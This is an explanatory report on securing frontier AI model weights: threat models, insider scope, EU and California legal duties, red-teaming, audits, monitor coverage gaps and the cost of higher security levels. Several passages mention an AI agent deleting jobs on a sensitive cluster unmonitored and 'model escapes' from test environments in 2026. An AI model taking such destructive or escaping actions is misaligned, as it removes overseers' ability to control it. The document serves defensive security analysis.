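In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Its models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are large companies with their own AI interests. Some of these companies' employees can physically reach the machines that hold decrypted weights. Habryka concluded that the promise had to cover espionage from within those companies, and that Anthropic probably couldn't stop it.

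Jason Clinton, of Anthropic's security team, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed models, including on cloud platforms, and had made no exceptions for particular hosts. He declined to discuss individual partnerships.

Clinton answered the charge that Anthropic had quietly exempted its hosts, but he did not say whether the protections would stop a host's technician, which was Habryka's main point. Both could be right if the same rules apply everywhere but work less well on machines Anthropic does not control.

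Part of the disagreement is about who counts as an insider. A technician at a cloud company doesn't work for Anthropic but has an insider's access to the hardware. Anthropic's policy leaves the technician out of scope if they count as a sophisticated insider, but covers them if they count as a corporate spy. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by listing its hosts' staff separately in the threat model and stating whether they are in scope.

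### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. The Code doesn't specify how capable those insiders might be, so a signatory that excludes only "sophisticated" ones could argue that it complies. The duty lasts until the signatory publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them. It does not apply to a model less capable than one the public can already download.

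California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum level of security, but it prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. A company that promised SL4 but only met SL2 could therefore be in more legal trouble than one that promised SL2 and met it.

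The two also differ on when a developer must report a theft. Under the EU Code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of becoming aware of it. In California, the theft of weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. If a government stole a model and used it without causing either, that provision would not require the developer to report the theft, even if the developer discovered it the next day.

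### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Georgakopoulos (2026), in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*, attributes the rating to two people familiar with the results. On this account, both companies can cope with conventional cyberattacks but remain vulnerable to advanced state espionage.

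Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disputed how the report characterised the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

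Anthropic's objection has some merit. Reviewers without internal access can study published policies, known incidents and what staff are willing to discuss, but they can't confirm that a control works or discover one that the company keeps secret. Their rating could therefore be too low if they miss a secret control, or too high if a control that looks good on paper has a gap.

Anthropic's own documents support the rating, though. RAND's SL3 includes insiders, and Anthropic's August risk report excludes sophisticated insiders from its scope. In the report, Anthropic also acknowledges that it does not meet the bar for stopping such insiders and well-equipped states, and says that no other frontier developer does either. The public case against OpenAI depends more on the anonymous sources and on Rosen's judgement. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a separate analysis, also puts frontier companies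 at broadly SL3.

The risk report lists ten controls on Anthropic's weights, including limits on outgoing traffic, approval by two people, hardware keys, and hourly logins for staff with powerful cloud accounts. Several match RAND's measures for SL3. Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten without identifying which six, so readers can't tell which controls to doubt.

Both companies are preparing for stronger attackers. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes their efforts against foreign spies, which reportedly include OpenAI hiring staff from the CIA. These recruits may know about state operations that never became public, but hiring them doesn't change a company's level of protection until it acts on their advice.

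### Ways to check a claim

Developers have four main ways to check whether they meet their target.

| Method | What the reviewers do | What they can show | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Try to break in, with permission | A route to the weights exists | No route exists |
| Audit | Compare settings and records with written rules | Staff follow the rules | The rules would stop a particular attacker |
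| Compromise assessment | Search systems for traces of an intruder | Somebody has been inside | Nobody has been inside |
| Incident review | Reconstruct a failure from logs | Why a control failed, and whom it affected | Events that the logs missed |

Red-teaming is the most direct of the four, but failed attempts prove less than people tend to expect. If ten independent attempts fail, the result is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with an attack that works one time in four. This follows from setting (1 − p)¹⁰ equal to 5%, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, which gives p ≈ 26%.

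What a test shows also depends on the testers' resources. Ten specialists working for three months resemble an OC3 operation, so their failure is some evidence of SL3 but almost none of SL5. Nobody can hire a red team that matches a leading state's top-priority operation. A developer that claims SL4 or SL5 can instead give the testers what a state would probably obtain, such as an administrator's account or a machine inside the building, and see whether the remaining defences hold.

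Testers should come from outside the team that built the system. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) described plans for external red teams that would simulate attacks by insiders and through software suppliers. In February and March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing the system that monitors how Anthropic's staff and agents use its models, and found several new vulnerabilities that would not have shown up in a check of whether the monitoring was switched on. Anthropic had fixed some of them by August.

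The monitoring also had limited coverage. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one monitor read only 0.2% of some internal traffic in which models used tools, and the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating happened in that traffic. If each exchange has an independent 0.2% chance of being read, the monitor has about an 18% chance of reading at least one exchange in a run of 100.

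An auditor who confirmed that the monitor existed and worked could miss this problem. Audits are better at catching neglect, such as accounts that nobody closed or approvals that nobody recorded. Anthropic's policy provides for a third-party review about once a year, but the review covers the policy's main procedural commitments, not "substantive outcomes". A perfect result would show that the company published its reports and followed its own process, but not that the weights are safe.

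Anthropic also plans to let outside reviewers read its risk reports with few redactions and publish their criticisms. The policy requires this when a report covers models that can automate AI research and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. These reviewers could at least learn which six security controls have caveats. The policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic, which is a sensible rule for any developer to adopt.

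A compromise assessment starts from the possibility that somebody has already broken in. Specialists search machines and logs for unexplained accounts, unfamiliar software and unusual transfers. If the chance of an existing intruder is c, and the specialists would detect one with probability d, the chance that an intruder remains after they find nothing is:

c(1 − d) / (1 − cd)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an intruder is present and a 50% chance that specialists would detect one. If they find nothing, the chance that an intruder is present falls to about 5%. If the intruder would be a state that the specialists would detect only one time in ten, the chance falls only to about 9%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a developer should ask what kind of intruder an assessment could have found before being reassured by the result.

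Incident reviews examine real failures, so nobody can dismiss them as artificial, but they depend on good records. From May 2025 to April 2026, outside workers who rated Claude's answers used the models without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. The setting that switched off the filters also stopped the software from recording which exchanges they would have flagged. About 50,000 people, vetted only by Anthropic's vendors, took part in roughly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no worrying misuse, but it could not recover the missing warnings or examine transcripts it no longer held.

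In another case, an AI agent deleted many computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because no monitor covered the agent. Staff noticed only because the jobs disappeared, so they might not have noticed an agent that copied something instead.

The April misuse of Claude Mythos Preview through contractors' access left a clearer record. The boundary failed in a data-collection platform used by outside vendors. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the gap the same day, but the model had been reachable for about two weeks. A reviewer should record both the 90-minute response, which reflects well on the team, and the roughly two weeks that a misused credential could work before anyone noticed.

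The four methods are most useful together. For example, a red team can try to copy a harmless dummy file, and the developer can then check whether its monitoring raised an alarm and whether an incident reviewer could reconstruct the attempt from the logs. If the team succeeds and the logs contain no trace of it, the developer has found failures in both prevention and logging from a single test.

### What the frameworks were missing in December 2025

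Checking a company's claim is difficult if the company never set a measurable target. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. They could have reached 52% by adopting the best practices already in one another's frameworks.

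Nearly all the frameworks lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk, capability thresholds at which the company would pause development, and a systematic search for unidentified risks. The study graded documents, so a company with good security and a vague policy would score badly. The missing limits are still a problem for weight security, because a developer that hasn't decided how large a chance of theft it will accept can't show that SL3 is enough, even if it can show that it has reached SL3.

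The lack of a search for unknown risks mattered within months. The model escapes of 2026 began in test environments, which several companies had not treated as a serious source of danger to outsiders.

### Whether SL4 and SL5 are worth the cost

One argument for levels above SL3 is that SL3 is not designed to stop theft by states, and frontier models are becoming more useful to them. Anthropic's risk report adds that theft becomes more attractive as developers block easier ways to copy or use a model, such as distilling it through false accounts or accessing it without identity checks. Developers are also adding data centres at many sites, some with less mature security than others.

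The buildings and chips needed for higher security levels take years to prepare, which is an argument for starting before anyone is sure those levels are necessary. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and support shared across these areas. The programme is meant to give the American government and industry the option of protecting models from the most capable states if that becomes strategically important. Nevo does not propose moving every model to SL5 at once.

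Sceptics doubt that SL5 is achievable because governments regularly lose classified information to one another, despite having more experience of keeping secrets than any AI company. That record is a good reason to distrust promises of complete protection, but a weaker reason not to try. Far fewer people need access to a file of weights than to a government's secrets. A stolen model also loses value as newer ones appear, so defences that delayed a theft by a year would still be worth having.

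The most common objection to stronger protection is that it slows work. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen told the Financial Times better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and restricting what employees can reach. Such measures could slow the development of new models, since a researcher on an isolated network can't simply install a new tool or send a large set of results to a colleague.

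A rough calculation helps to show how much delay is worth accepting. Suppose a developer leads a rival by L months, a theft would eliminate the lead, and better security would reduce the chance of theft from p to q at the cost of d months' delay. The expected lead is L(1 − p) without the measures and (L − d)(1 − q) with them. The measures preserve more of the lead if:

d < L(p − q) / (1 − q)

If the developer has a six-month lead and the chance of theft falls from 50% to 10%, it should accept a delay of up to about 2.7 months. If the chance falls only from 15% to 10%, the limit is about ten days. The answer depends mostly on probabilities that nobody knows well, and the calculation counts only the developer's lead. Harm to the public from a stolen model would justify a longer delay, while a rival about to catch up without stealing anything would make the delay harder to accept.

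A single company has less reason than society to accept the delay, because it bears the whole burden while much of the benefit goes to other people. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more." A common requirement would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, but only among the developers it covers. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise, which would help companies estimate those unknown probabilities.

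SL5 would also make a company less open. Its researchers could discuss less with colleagues elsewhere, and outside evaluators might have to work inside a guarded building. The public would learn less too, since a detailed account of a defence can help an attacker. A company could start using security as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. Outside reviewers who can read the full reports and publish their conclusions are a partial remedy, provided the company doesn't choose only friendly ones.

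Deleting stray copies, closing unused accounts and protecting stored weights hardly affect research, whereas moving all training and research to an isolated network affects nearly everyone. A reasonable plan in December 2026 would be to complete SL3 everywhere, including test environments and partners' sites, and to apply SL4 first to unreleased models that are well ahead of anything the public can download. The developer could start now on the parts of SL5 with the longest lead times, such as buildings and hardware, and postpone the decision to isolate all research. It would need to set a date or a capability threshold for that decision in advance, because there will always be an unfinished model that gives it a reason to delay.

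### A checklist for judging a threat model

A reviewer can ask the team for evidence of each of the following:

1. **Copies.** The team has listed every copy of the weights, including backups, old checkpoints and partners' copies, and somebody has recently searched for others.
2. **Attackers.** For each asset, the team has named the strongest attacker it intends to stop and those it has decided not to stop.
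3. **Insiders.** Employees, contractors, evaluators and cloud hosts' technicians have separate entries.
4. **Models.** Tested models and AI agents appear as actors, with a list of everything they could reach if a sandbox failed.
5. **Types of loss.** The team has considered tampering, deletion and distillation as well as theft.
6. **Harm to others.** The estimates include harm outside the company, and a named person has the authority to stop work and warn those affected.
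7. **Assumptions.** Each one has supporting evidence, a date and somebody responsible for checking it again.
8. **Requirements.** Each one has an owner, a deadline and a test that it could fail.
9. **Testers.** People from outside the team have tried to defeat the defences, with resources or a head start comparable to those of the intended attacker.
10. **Records.** Staff have rehearsed an investigation and confirmed that the logs contain what they would need.
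11. **Changes.** The team reviews the model after an incident, a new supplier, a more capable AI model or a relevant research result, without waiting for an annual date.
12. **Failures.** The team can point to a control that failed a test and explain how it fixed it. If nothing has ever failed, the tests were probably too easy.
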